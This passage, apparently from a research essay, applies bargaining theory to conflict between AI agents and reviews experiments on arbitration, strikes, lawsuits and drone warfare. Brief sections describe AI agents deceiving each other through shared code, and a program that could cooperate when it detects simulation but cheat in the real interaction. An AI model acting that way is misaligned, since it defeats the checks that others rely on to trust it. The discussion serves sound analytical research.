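3. B's procedure looks for both commitments. If it finds them, it discloses everything, and otherwise it discloses nothing.
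4. A confirms that B is strong and hands over 0.6, and there is no war.

B gets 0.6 instead of 0.59, and A keeps 0.4 instead of the 0.39 it could expect from fighting a strong B. A weak B can't claim the same terms, because the inspection would show that it is weak.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under procedures of this kind, any division can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least what it could secure while the other tried to punish it. This includes every such division that wastes nothing. The sides don't need an arbitrator, but each must be able to bind itself and prove that it has. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could do this.

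Low conflict costs also make B less willing to rely on A's promise. In the example, B gains only 0.01 by avoiding war and loses 0.05 if A attacks the weak point. B should therefore disclose only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 20 per cent. If fighting cost each side 0.2, B would gain 0.2 from the deal and would accept it even if it were sure of betrayal.

The agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what each agent's procedure allowed, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent would still have to show that the code it had shared controlled its behaviour.

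The two procedures must also avoid waiting for each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a program that simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart does, but with a small probability cooperates without completing this check. The program must not be able to tell whether it is being simulated, because otherwise it could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the real interaction.

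A cheater can exploit the small probability of unchecked cooperation. If it is 1 per cent, the formula limits the gain from cheating to about 2 per cent of the most that any side could win. That gain hardly matters when a war would destroy 40 per cent of the prize, but when a war would destroy only 2 per cent (C = 0.02), it is as large as the loss from the war itself. The agents can lower the probability, but their programs then have to simulate each other for longer.

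It might be hard to get agents from different developers to do any of this. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, where an agent with different training may not be able to read them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical. Agents that can read each other's programs may also use that access to deceive. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner in which language-model agents played such games and both cooperated and deceived.

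### Simulated and small-scale fights

Two agents could also let copies of themselves fight in a simulation, or fight a small real battle, and divide the prize according to the result. A single simulated fight for the whole prize works like drawing lots, and the loser must be unable to start a real war afterward.

The agents could instead run many simulated fights to estimate the odds. If the sides are evenly matched, 25 fights give an estimate with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, which is a quarter of C when C is 0.4. When C is 0.02, reducing the standard deviation to a quarter of C, or half a percentage point, takes 10,000 fights. Copies might need few resources to simulate that many battles, but fighting 10,000 small real ones could use up more resources than a war.

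An inaccurate simulation can still prevent a war if both sides accept its result. But an agent with a secret weapon has reason to leave it out of the simulation. If it does, it will know that the simulation understates its strength, so it won't accept a division based on the result.

### Why strength may stay hard to judge

Goldstein argues that the strength of AI systems is unusually hard to estimate. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and such a war might be mainly about control of information and networks, with few precedents. Training also gives AI systems methods that nobody designed and that people can't easily interpret, and an AI may use surprising strategies in situations unlike its tests.

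Goldstein accepts that both sides could find the odds hard to judge and still agree about them, but he thinks humans and AI systems would often disagree because they analyse evidence differently. People who assume that AI can never be more than an obedient tool may be certain they would win and see no need to bargain. Bluffing may also work better when neither side has a good idea of the other's strength.

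These arguments are weaker for two AI agents. Agents built from the same model might read the evidence in the same way and make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes would not stop them from reaching a deal. Each could still have secrets about its hardware, its number of copies or its plans.

Experience may reduce the uncertainty, though in one historical case states gained that experience from real battles. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) describes a study by Tchaouchev of the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century. According to the study, uncertainty about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict at first, and later demonstrations on the battlefield reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs into line.

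Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable AI systems might fail to solve the problem by disclosure. Early in a period of rapid AI progress, an agent that spends time making itself transparent might fall behind its rivals. AI systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other's workings or design more transparent successors. Finally, to find out how willing a complex agent is to fight, a rival might have to run computationally intensive simulations of what the agent would do in many different situations.

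The first two obstacles might disappear as AI systems improve. The third could remain, because more capable agents are better at inspecting others but may also be harder to inspect.

### Learning one's own strength

An agent could also use copies to learn about itself, for example by having them attack a model of a rival's defences. States do something similar with military exercises. One purpose of Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises was to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be.

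Gibilisco and colleagues show that this kind of learning can cause wars. In their model, neither side knows B's strength at first. B can spend resources to learn it in secret, and A then makes a single offer without knowing whether B has learned it.

The table applies their formulas to the case where B's strength affects only the odds of winning, with W = 0.2 and C = 0.02.

| Cost to B of learning its strength, as a share of the prize | Whether B learns it | Chance of war |
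|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5% | Never | 0% |
| 1% | Sometimes | 69% |
| Just over 0.1% | Sometimes | 94% |
| Less than 0.1% | Always | 90% |

If learning its own strength would take B too many resources, A offers what B would expect from a war on average, and B has no reason to refuse. If learning takes very few resources, B always knows its strength, and A makes a low offer that only a weak B accepts. Between these extremes, A sometimes makes the low offer when B hasn't learned its strength. B then refuses even if it is weak, because it expects an average result from war.

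Throughout the model, war is most likely when learning costs are moderate, and it is much less likely when fighting is costly. If learning costs 1 per cent of the prize and C is 0.4, the chance of war is about 14 per cent.

For copyable agents, easy self-testing could therefore be worse than shared ignorance. In the table, the chance of war rises from zero to 69 per cent if copies cut the cost of learning from 5 per cent of the prize to 1 per cent. The danger comes from keeping the results private. A deal would be easier if an agent could prove its results to its rival without exposing a weak point.

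### When checking costs more than fighting

The two sides together gain at most C by avoiding a fight, so inspections are worth less to them as C falls. An inspection is worth even less than C if they might have avoided the fight without it. In the model of uncertain strength with W = 0.2, a perfect inspection saves them their expected losses from war, which fall from 5 per cent of the prize at C = 0.1 to 1.8 per cent at C = 0.02.

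If a perfect check costs 3 per cent of the prize, it is worth buying only when C is between about 0.04 and 0.16. Above that range, war is too rare to justify the expense, and below it, war does too little damage. Once C is below 0.03, even a certain war costs less than the check. Two rational agents could then decline a check that would have prevented a war.

B may refuse an inspection even when the two sides together would gain from it. If A makes the demands and knows B's exact strength, it can leave B with no more than B would get by fighting. A weak B would lose the better terms it sometimes gets when A is uncertain of its strength, and a strong B would gain nothing. To get B to agree, A would have to promise it a share of the savings first, and at C = 0.02 those savings are very small.

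This problem arises when fighting itself becomes cheaper. If C falls because the prize has grown, inspections can still be worthwhile. Suppose a check costs $3. If the prize is $2,000 and a war costs the two sides $40 in total, C is 0.02 and the check saves them an average of $36. If the prize is $100 and a war costs them $2 in total, C is still 0.02, but the check saves them an average of $1.80, which is less than it costs.

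Agents that expect many disputes could spread the cost of building inspection tools across all of them. Outsiders might also pay. In the earlier example where every war harmed bystanders by 30 per cent of the prize, a perfect check at C = 0.02 would save the bystanders 15 times as much as it saved the fighters. A government could therefore have good reason to fund or require inspections, even when the agents would rather fight.

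### Commitments that clash

Two agents can fight even when both know the odds and costs exactly. The 2026 essay *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, that have no private information and can make fully credible commitments. Before they bargain, each can restrict what it will later accept. If Alice has committed to demanding 50 per cent of a resource and Bob to demanding 70 per cent, bargaining fails and each does what it committed to do in that case, which may be to fight.

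Each agent might commit early, hoping the other will adapt. Alice might also refuse to find out what Bob has committed to, so that he can't gain by committing first, but Bob might do the same. Their commitments could then clash before either knows what the other has done.

Low conflict costs make a rigid early commitment more dangerous. Suppose that Alice, before she knows the odds, commits never to accept less than half, and that the two sides split the total cost of fighting, C, equally. When C = 0.4, Bob will fight rather than accept half only if his chance of winning is above 70 per cent, but when C = 0.02, he will fight if it is above 51 per cent.

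Low costs need not make a clash more likely if both sides know the odds before they commit. Suppose the odds are even and a clash would cost each side C/2. Alice can insist on half or on half plus C/2, which is the most Bob would accept. Compared with insisting on half, the higher demand gains her C/2 if Bob gives way and loses her C/2 if he insists on half and they clash. The higher demand is therefore worth making only if Bob gives way more than half the time, whatever the value of C.

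A greater ability to commit does not remove this risk, and Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to carry out threats more often. He suggests that agents could commit in advance to a second bargaining process if their first commitments clash, and to a third if the second fails.

A commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposes replacing all-out conflict with limited punishments. In one example, both sides insist on 51 per cent, and each destroys a little of what the other receives until both have 47 per cent. That wastes 6 per cent of the prize, far less than a war at C = 0.4 but three times as much as a war at C = 0.02.

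## Experiments, strikes and lawsuits in which the cost of a dispute varied

In laboratory games, researchers can repeat a dispute over a few dollars as often as they like and change only the cost of disagreement, which they can't do with wars. Strikes and lawsuits provide further evidence because they are common enough to count, and their costs vary widely from person to person.

### Arbitration as a cheap fallback

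Much of the laboratory work grew out of the question of whether binding arbitration makes unions and employers disagree more often about pay. In parts of the American public sector, when the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator imposes a settlement instead of the workers going on strike. This saves both sides the cost of a strike, but it also gives them less reason to agree on their own.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990), pairs of people had to split a sum of money. If they failed to agree, they lost the whole sum in some rounds, and an arbitrator divided it in others. The researchers drew the arbitrator's awards from the same underlying distribution throughout, so they could compare arbitration rules under the same uncertainty. Disputes were much rarer when failing to agree meant losing the whole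 sum.

Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, note that all these pairs bargained without an arbitrator before they bargained with one. This order is unlikely to explain the result, since experience usually makes disputes rarer. A bigger problem is that the arbitrator hands out the whole sum, so risk-neutral bargainers lose nothing on average by failing to agree. C is then zero for them, and a high dispute rate might only show that they didn't care whether they settled.

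Ashenfelter and colleagues found fewer disputes when the arbitrator's awards varied more, which suggests that some bargainers cared about the uncertainty. IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution* describes such uncertainty as a kind of cost that encourages risk-averse people to settle. Bolton and Katok point out that the result also fits people who enjoy a small gamble but not a large one.

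Bolton and Katok's own experiment made arbitration costly for everyone. Students at Penn State University played 12 rounds with the same partner, with 25 pairs in each version of the game. In each round, both players proposed a division of 100 chips, worth 24 cents each. If the proposals clashed, each player saw the other's proposal and either accepted it or stood firm. If both stood firm, they had a dispute. In one version, both players got nothing in a dispute, so C was 1. In the other, an arbitrator gave them an average of 45 chips each, so a dispute cost the pair 10 chips and C was 0.1.

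| What happened after a dispute | C | Disputes in rounds 1–6 | Disputes in rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players got nothing | 1 | 18% | 7% |
| An arbitrator gave each about 45 chips | 0.1 | 37% | 22% |

Cutting C to a tenth doubled the dispute rate in the early rounds and more than tripled it in the later ones. The players' proposals started about 20 chips apart in both versions, but players were more willing to stand firm when an arbitrator would settle the dispute.

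Pairs with an arbitrator also learned more slowly. A dispute made a pair less likely to have another one, mainly because both players moderated their next proposals. With an arbitrator, the proposals moved closer together much more slowly. The direct effect of a dispute on later disputes was also weaker with an arbitrator, though the difference was statistically significant in only two of Bolton and Katok's three estimates.

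The 18 per cent in the top row is hard to explain by misjudgment. Each player knew what the chips were worth to the other, there were no odds of victory to estimate, and a dispute left both with nothing. But when every possible split is better than a dispute, each player can hope that the other will back down, and sometimes neither does. Bolton and Katok take their results to support the economist Thomas Schelling's view of bargaining as a struggle to establish commitment. So high costs do not rule out the kind of clash that can occur between agents with rigid commitments, although the students clashed far less once they knew their partners.

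*The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, by Kritikos, found a similar gap. About 10 per cent of negotiations failed when failure meant getting nothing, and one in three failed when an arbitrator could choose any award. Under final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must pick one side's last proposal, disputes rose only slightly and 80 per cent of pairs split the money equally. But Ashenfelter and colleagues found at least as many disputes under final-offer arbitration as when the arbitrator could choose any award. The dispute rate can therefore depend on the rules of the fallback as well as its cost, and the effect of those rules is not always in the same direction.

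Real pay talks mostly fit the laboratory results. Bolton and Katok cite substantial evidence that unions and employers are less likely to settle on their own when arbitration is available. However, it is hard to find negotiations that differ only in access to arbitration. Critics of Currie and McConnell's 1991 study of the Canadian public sector argued that it assigned over 30 per cent of the negotiations to the wrong dispute procedure, but these critics also found that its main results held after correction. Disputes can also become rarer while arbitration stays available. Between 1978 and 1987, New Jersey's police officers and firefighters increasingly reached agreements without an arbitrator's award. Lester, who studied them, attributed this mainly to experience.

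### A preventive war at three prices

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, varied the cost of fighting more directly. Students at Nanjing Audit University played a game about facing a growing rival. Two players bargain over 10 tokens and then over another 10. In each stage the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight is for all 20 tokens and ends the game. The declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second. Fighting costs each player 1, 5 or 9 tokens, so C is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

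The rising player can hand over at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has little reason to hand over more after growing stronger. The declining player can expect 0.8 × 20 tokens minus the cost of fighting if it fights at once, which is 15, 11 or 7 tokens for costs of 1, 5 or 9. A risk-neutral declining player who cares only about tokens should therefore fight if the cost is 1 or 5, and accept any first offer above 7 if the cost is 9.

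Forty students played at a cost of 1, eighty at a cost of 5 and forty at a cost of 9, each for 20 rounds with changing partners. The last column of the table is the 20 tokens at stake minus what the two players earned on average.

| Cost of fighting to each player | C | Fights in the first stage | Fights after an offer of all 10 tokens | Average combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.1 | 72% | 65% | 1.5 tokens |
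| 5 tokens | 0.5 | 57% | 47% | 6.1 tokens |
| 9 tokens | 0.9 | 27% | 8% | 5.2 tokens |

This is some of the clearest evidence from experiments with human players that people fight more often when fighting costs less. The theory predicts certain war at a cost of either 1 or 5 tokens, but the students fought noticeably more often at 1. They seem to have responded to how much they could gain by fighting, which was 5 tokens more than the best offer when the cost was 1, but only 1 token more when the cost was 5. Losses from fighting were largest at intermediate costs, as in the earlier model of uncertain strength, and smallest at a cost of 1 token, even though the students fought most often there.

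Part of the fighting at a cost of 9 came from a sense of fairness. An offer of 10 tokens is half of everything at stake, and many declining players fought rather than accept lower offers that were still better than what they could expect from a fight. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these players were willing to pay to teach their opponents a lesson. If so, they succeeded, because the rising players learned to offer all 10 tokens and fights almost disappeared in the later rounds.

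The same equal split did much less to prevent fighting when fighting cost little. About two thirds of declining players who received all 10 tokens at a cost of 1 fought anyway, since they could expect 15 from fighting. Abbink and colleagues conclude that the size of the offer no longer mattered at this cost. But the test they cite shows no clear difference between the effect of a full offer at a cost of 1 and its effect at a cost of 5, which suggests that a full offer still reduced fighting somewhat.

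Other changes reduced fighting about as much as higher costs did. At a cost of 5 tokens, letting the players exchange messages for two minutes before each round cut the rate of first-stage fights from 57 to 29 per cent, close to the rate at a cost of 9. Playing with the same partner throughout cut it to 37 per cent. When the rising player's promise for the second stage was binding, the rate was still 44 per cent, although the theory predicts no fighting. Many rising players offered too little even when they could have promised enough.

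In the laboratory experiments reported in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), the commitment problem again sharply increased conflict. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This may be because players who fear that a rival will become stronger already have a reason to fight, with or without private information. The result doesn't show that private information is harmless between sides whose strength is stable.

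### Bargaining with hidden limits

In *The relationship between uncertainty, the contract zone, and efficiency*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Wang (1995) varied both the width of the bargaining range and what people knew, to see how the two interact. They used 80 pairs of students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University. One person in each pair played a manager and the other a worker, and they negotiated a wage through computer terminals. Each had a reservation value, the highest wage the manager could pay without a loss or the lowest the worker could take. The range between these limits was about $2 wide for some pairs and $6 for others. In half the pairs, each person knew the other's limit. The rest knew only that the other person's limit lay in an interval $2 wide.

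Each minute without an agreement cost the manager 15 cents and the worker 10 cents. Almost everyone was likely to settle within the ten minutes allowed, so the experiment measured how long they took.

| | Limits known | Limits hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Range about $2 wide | 108 seconds | 329 seconds |
| Range about $6 wide | 150 seconds | 275 seconds |

People bargained for much longer when they couldn't see each other's limits. With a narrow range, the delay left these pairs with an average of only 46 per cent of what they could have shared. With a wide range they kept 82 per cent, partly because each minute cost little compared with $6.

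These figures fit the idea that the effect of costs depends on their size relative to the uncertainty. The hidden limit could vary by up to the full width of the range when the range was narrow, but by only a third of it when the range was wide. Bluffing followed the same pattern, with at least one person exaggerating their limit in 35 per cent of the pairs with a narrow range and hidden limits, and hardly anyone doing so in the other groups.

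When both people knew the limits, a wider range seemed to slow them down. An earlier experiment by Malouf and Roth also found that people took longer to divide lottery tickets when the range was wide and both sides could see it, though delay cost them nothing. The economist Vincent Crawford had suggested that when there is more to gain by holding out, both sides may be more tempted to commit themselves to incompatible demands. However, Babcock and colleagues had only about 20 pairs in each group, and the evidence that extra width affects settlement times differently when limits are known than when they are hidden is borderline. Despite the slower bargaining, pairs who knew the limits kept 91 per cent of what they could have gained from a wide range, compared with 80 per cent from a narrow one. Extra width helped them much less than it helped pairs with hidden limits.

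Appeals to fairness did not speed up agreement. Pairs in which someone made one kept a smaller share of the available gain, whereas those in which someone suggested the midpoint of the range kept a larger share. These are correlations, and people may start to talk about fairness once the bargaining is already going badly.

Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, studied games in which only one player knows how much money there is to divide. That player can always claim the sum is small, and the other may have to risk a breakdown to test the claim. Suppose the sum is equally likely to be $10 or $2. An uninformed player who demands nearly $10 gets it half the time, for an average of almost $5, which is better than a safe demand of just under $2. If the sum is equally likely to be $10 or $6, the safe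 demand is better because it brings in nearly $6.

Forsythe and colleagues compared games in which the informed player's incentive to lie makes some strikes unavoidable with games in which efficient bargaining would produce no strikes. This distinction explained much of the pattern of strikes. They also found that their players differed a lot in altruism and in their attitudes to risk. People may therefore be uncertain about each other even when the payoffs are public. For example, a player may know that a partner would lose $24 in a dispute without knowing how much that partner resents an unequal offer.

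### Strikes

Like a war, a strike costs both sides money they could have saved by settling at the start. Tournadre and Villeval (2001) call this Hicks's paradox, after the economist John Hicks, and describe how models with private information can explain it.

The joint-cost theory holds that strikes are less frequent when they cost the two sides more in total, and it need not assume that either side has secrets. According to Bolton and Katok, Reder and Neumann set out the reasoning in 1980. A union and a firm that bargain every few years learn each other's habits and develop protocols for reaching agreement. A protocol prevents strikes only if both sides do what the other has come to expect, which means giving up some chances to press for more. They have more reason to make these concessions if a strike would be expensive for both.

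Reder and Neumann tested the theory on strike records from American manufacturing industries. Strikes were rarer where they cost more and where the two sides had more experience of bargaining with each other. Tracy's research on American contract negotiations, which Babcock and colleagues describe, offers weak evidence of a similar pattern. Strikes tended to be shorter at firms whose shares earned a higher return, perhaps because those firms and their workers had more to lose.

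Records like these cannot fully separate the cost of a strike from everything else that varies between industries. A firm that expects a strike may build up stocks so that it can keep selling, in which case the expectation of a strike lowers its cost. Similarly, companies may avoid trading with a country if they expect a war with it. Industries where strikes are expensive may also attract more skilled negotiators. And the theory adds the two sides' costs together, whereas in the model of uncertain costs the result depended heavily on whose costs changed.

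Sopher (1990), in *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, avoided these problems by testing the theory in a laboratory. Pairs of players divided a sum of money that shrank each time they failed to agree, and both knew all the amounts. The results gave the joint-cost theory some support. But strikes were frequent and did not disappear as the players gained experience, even though every strike destroyed money.

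Private information is evidently not needed for strikes. A review of bargaining experiments by the economist Alvin Roth, which Bolton and Katok cite, found similar dispute rates in games with private information, games without it, and real negotiations. Roth therefore doubted that models of private information had found the underlying cause of disagreement. Babcock and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about this conclusion, because hiding the limits had a large effect on how long people bargained, which a count of disputes doesn't measure.

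### Lawsuits

Most legal disputes could also end in a deal that both sides prefer to a trial. The usual economic model of settlement has the same algebra as mutual optimism. Suppose a court will award the plaintiff J if the plaintiff wins. The plaintiff puts the chance of that at pP and the defendant puts it at pD, and a trial would cost them kP and kD in legal fees. The plaintiff will not settle for less than pP × J − kP, and the defendant will not pay more than pD × J + kD. They go to trial if

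(pP − pD) × J > kP + kD.

The case settles unless the gap between the awards the two sides expect is larger than their combined legal costs. Dividing this inequality by the award, J, gives the earlier condition for an impasse, with C as the combined legal costs divided by J.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and the plaintiff thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of winning while the defendant thinks she has a 50 per cent chance. If a trial costs each side $15,000, the plaintiff will accept $55,000 or more and the defendant will pay up to $65,000, so they can settle. If the cost falls to $5,000 each and their estimates stay the same, the plaintiff will accept no less than $65,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $55,000, so they go to trial.

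*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* contrasts two main explanations for failed bargains, private information and biased judgment, and uses litigants who are both too optimistic as an example. Courts can reduce private information by making the sides exchange evidence before the trial, but if each side is biased in its own favour, they might read the same evidence and still disagree just as much about the likely result.

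Legal costs encourage settlement only if settling would still avoid them. If each side expects to spend $15,000 on a trial and has spent $12,000 of it by the day before, settling then saves the two sides a total of $6,000, down from $30,000 at the start. The lawyers' preparation might narrow the disagreement over the likely award by more than that $24,000 drop. If it doesn't, the case can become harder to settle as the trial approaches.

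Fee rules change the range too. In the examples so far, each side pays its own lawyers. Under a loser-pays rule, the loser also pays the winner's lawyers. The total cost of a trial, K, stays the same, but the sides are now fighting over the fees as well as the award. They go to trial if

(pP − pD) × (J + K) > K.

With an award of $100,000 and combined fees of $30,000, a trial requires a gap of more than 30 percentage points if each side pays its own fees, but only about 23 points if the loser pays. The fees are the same under both rules, but C is lower when the loser pays because the stakes are larger. This calculation assumes that both sides are risk-neutral. A loser-pays rule also makes a trial riskier, so it could make cautious people more willing to settle.

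Legal costs also affect who sues. If a trial costs $5,000, a plaintiff with a 20 per cent chance of winning $10,000 would lose $3,000 on average by going to court, so the threat to sue is not credible. If the trial costs $1,000, the plaintiff would gain $1,000 on average, and the threat becomes credible. Cheaper trials can therefore create new disputes as well as make existing ones harder to settle.

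Court records are hard to interpret because legal costs affect which cases are filed, and litigants partly choose those costs. If legal fees fall, people file many small or doubtful claims that nobody would have filed before. The share of cases that goes to trial could then fall even if every older kind of case became harder to settle. Litigants also hire more and better lawyers for cases they care about or expect to fight to the end. In a simple comparison, expensive cases could therefore look especially likely to reach trial, even though they were expensive because the litigants expected a trial.

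### From students and litigants to AI agents

The most obvious weakness of the experiments is their small stakes. Bolton and Katok's students earned about $16 each. In the bargaining model, the size of the prize doesn't matter as long as the costs stay in proportion to it, but it matters to people, who take risks with $16 that they would not take with their homes or their lives. Abbink and colleagues similarly note the gap between losing a few yuan and losing hundreds of millions of lives. An AI agent with secure backups might treat losing one copy more as a student treats losing a few dollars than as a president treats losing a city. If so, the experiments would still be a poor guide to war between states but a somewhat better one to disputes between such agents.

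Findings about human feelings of fairness are harder to apply to AI agents. In several of these games people agreed on equal splits even when a selfish player could have demanded more. More than half of the settlements in Bolton and Katok's study were exactly equal. An obvious split helps people to coordinate, and AI agents that learned from human writing might find the same split obvious. But Abbink and colleagues' results suggest that an equal split prevents conflict best when it is also better than fighting. If two agents have a combined conflict cost of only 0.02 and one of them has a 70 per cent chance of winning, an even split lies far outside the bargaining range. Even agents that strongly prefer equality would then have to choose between an even split and a fight that one of them expects to win.

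An authority also enforced the outcomes of these disputes. A computer paid out the winnings in the laboratory, an arbitrator's award is binding, and a court can seize the property of a defendant who refuses to pay. People can therefore risk losing a cheap trial, because the winner cannot go on to take everything else they own. AI agents that fight outside any legal system would have no such protection, and a low cost of fighting would not limit what the loser has to give up. If their owners instead sent such disputes to a court or an arbitrator, the agents might quarrel more often than they would under the threat of a ruinous fight, but with much less at risk each time.

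Copyable agents are also likely to learn differently from disputes. The pairs in Bolton and Katok's experiment learned from their disputes, and they learned faster when the disputes cost them more. An agent that loses little by fighting has a weaker reason to change its approach. If it restarts from a backup it saved before the fight, it may not remember what went wrong unless someone saved a record or its opponent reminds it. Practicing against a copy of its opponent could make up for some of this lost learning.

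## Drones and cyber operations as cheap ways to fight

States already have ways to fight that spare their own people. The crew of an armed drone can sit thousands of miles from the target, and a hacker can attack another country's computers without leaving home. A state that loses a drone loses equipment but no lives, which puts it in a similar position to an agent that loses one of its copies. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports that more than 80 countries operate aerial drones, so there is now some evidence of how people behave when an attack puts none of their own side at risk.

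### The attacker's costs and the target's

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, apply the bargaining model to drones. Drones make war less costly and so narrow the bargaining range, the opposite of the effect nuclear weapons had. An enemy could shoot down the entire American drone fleet without killing anyone. Drones also need fewer large bases near the fighting, so the attacker depends less on allies who might want concessions in return. Drones lower the attacker's costs most when the enemy can neither destroy them nor easily retaliate, which was true of many of the militant groups that the United States has attacked with drones since 2002.

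Drones don't always save much money. Lin-Greenberg puts the cost of a Predator drone at just over $4 million and that of a similarly capable crewed plane at $17 million. But the American drone that Iran shot down in 2019 cost $130 million, and drones need support staff and infrastructure on the ground.

C includes the target's losses as well as the attacker's, and drones may not reduce the target's losses. Walsh and Schulzke note that accurate weapons do the enemy more harm. The figures below are for two evenly matched sides fighting over a prize worth 1.

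| How the attacker fights | Attacker's cost | Target's cost | C | Shares for the attacker that both sides prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground raid | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 35–65% |
| Drones that do as much damage as the raid | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 49–65% |
| Drones that do more damage than the raid | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 49–79% |

If the drones do as much damage as the raid, the bargaining range shrinks by almost half. If they do nearly twice as much damage, the range stays as wide as before, but the attacker can get much better terms. Drones therefore narrow the range only if they save the attacker more than they add to the target's losses.

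Drones could also make misjudgment less likely. Lin-Greenberg describes Mahnken, Sharp and Kim's proposal for "deterrence by detection", in which drones would watch a rival's forces and reveal preparations for an attack. Each side would then know more about the other. If uncertainty about strength (W) fell by a larger proportion than the cost of war (C), war would become less likely.

### Fewer casualties and support for force

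Critics of drones worry that leaders will fight more readily if none of their own soldiers can die. Peter Singer, who writes about military technology, argues that politicians take decisions about war less seriously when they can avoid the political consequences of casualties. Kaag and Kreps see the public's reluctance to lose soldiers as one of the main ways citizens hold a government to account.

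It is hard to tell from past wars how much this reluctance matters. Walsh and Schulzke cite a study by Burk, who found that public support for the US intervention in Somalia had already dropped before the battle in which 18 American soldiers died. Because the United States withdrew after that battle, many people concluded that the American public would not tolerate casualties. Also, when fear of casualties prevents a war, there are no casualty figures to compare with the polls.

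Walsh and Schulzke therefore tested the idea with an experiment, which they ran on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and again on 1,202 Americans from an online labour market. Each person read a mock news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, with the type of attack assigned at random. Respondents rated the plan on a seven-point scale and estimated how likely it was to succeed, to result in American deaths and to kill civilians.

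In both samples, people supported drone strikes more than ground attacks. They expected far fewer American casualties from drones but about the same chance of success and the same risk to civilians, which suggests that the safety of American soldiers explained the preference. But the difference in support was modest. A large share of people supported the attack whatever the weapon, and respondents saw little difference between drones and crewed aircraft, perhaps because they thought American pilots were already fairly safe.

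The choice of scenario may have limited the effect. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment after a year of terrorist attacks in the United States, Belgium and France, and they found elsewhere that Americans were more willing to use force against terrorists than for any other purpose they tested. If most people already want to attack, a safer weapon can't add much support. Participants also read that the bases belonged to a group that had tried to bomb an American airliner, so the experiment provides little evidence about disputes in which the case for force is weak.

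Another experiment offered respondents a peaceful alternative, and they consistently wanted to try it before any kind of attack. Walsh and Schulzke found no sign that drones made people careless enough about war to choose a drone strike when a peaceful approach looked promising.

Drones may also make people less tolerant of civilian deaths. In another experiment, people read about an attack that killed civilians. Those who had first read that the weapon was accurate felt more regret and disappointment than those who expected it to be inaccurate, although the outcome was the same. Respondents were also less concerned about civilians when the aircraft had a pilot on board, even though the enemy in the story couldn't attack it. Taking soldiers out of danger therefore removes the risk to them as a reason for restraint, but may strengthen concern about civilian deaths.

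Leaders can start small operations without much public debate, so public opinion only partly explains their use of drones. *Is Technology the Answer?* (Walsh, 2018) describes how quickly the American drone campaign grew. The United States carried out 36 strikes in Pakistan in 2008 and 122 in 2010, and extended the campaign to Yemen, Libya, Iraq and Syria. The first targets were leaders of groups such as al-Qaeda that attacked the United States. Later targets included ordinary fighters and groups whose main enemy was their own government.

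Walsh sees this expansion as an example of low costs encouraging a country to use force for more purposes. Most of the strikes outside major war zones were also covert, so legislators, courts and journalists examined them less closely than they would a conventional operation. The growing number of strikes fits the critics' argument, but it doesn't show how many the United States would have carried out without drones, using crewed aircraft or special forces.

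### After the loss of a drone

Drones may affect how a crisis develops as well as whether it starts. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action in return. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Those two incidents may have differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg designed a series of wargames that differed only in the type of aircraft. The players were 28 people with military experience, in seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to respond to a crisis between two fictional countries, Dakastan and Katunia. Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance plane flying over Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams learned that the plane was a drone, and the other three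 that it had carried a crew of four, all of whom died.

| | Teams that lost a drone | Teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 4 | 3 |
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military mission to recover wreckage or bodies | 1, only if it was easy | 2 |

The teams that had lost a drone suggested responses such as a diplomatic protest, a show of force or fighter escorts for later flights. Players joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator." The mood was different on the teams that had lost a crew. Several players insisted on bringing the bodies home, even though that meant sending forces into Katunia.

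Seven games is a small sample, but such a clear split is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes whatever the aircraft, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment with 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived.

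The players were military personnel, and elected leaders might care more about public opinion. Nobody played Katunia, so the games ended before it could respond. Lin-Greenberg also expects a country's patience to wear out if it loses many drones. One team that had lost a drone threatened to use force if it lost another.

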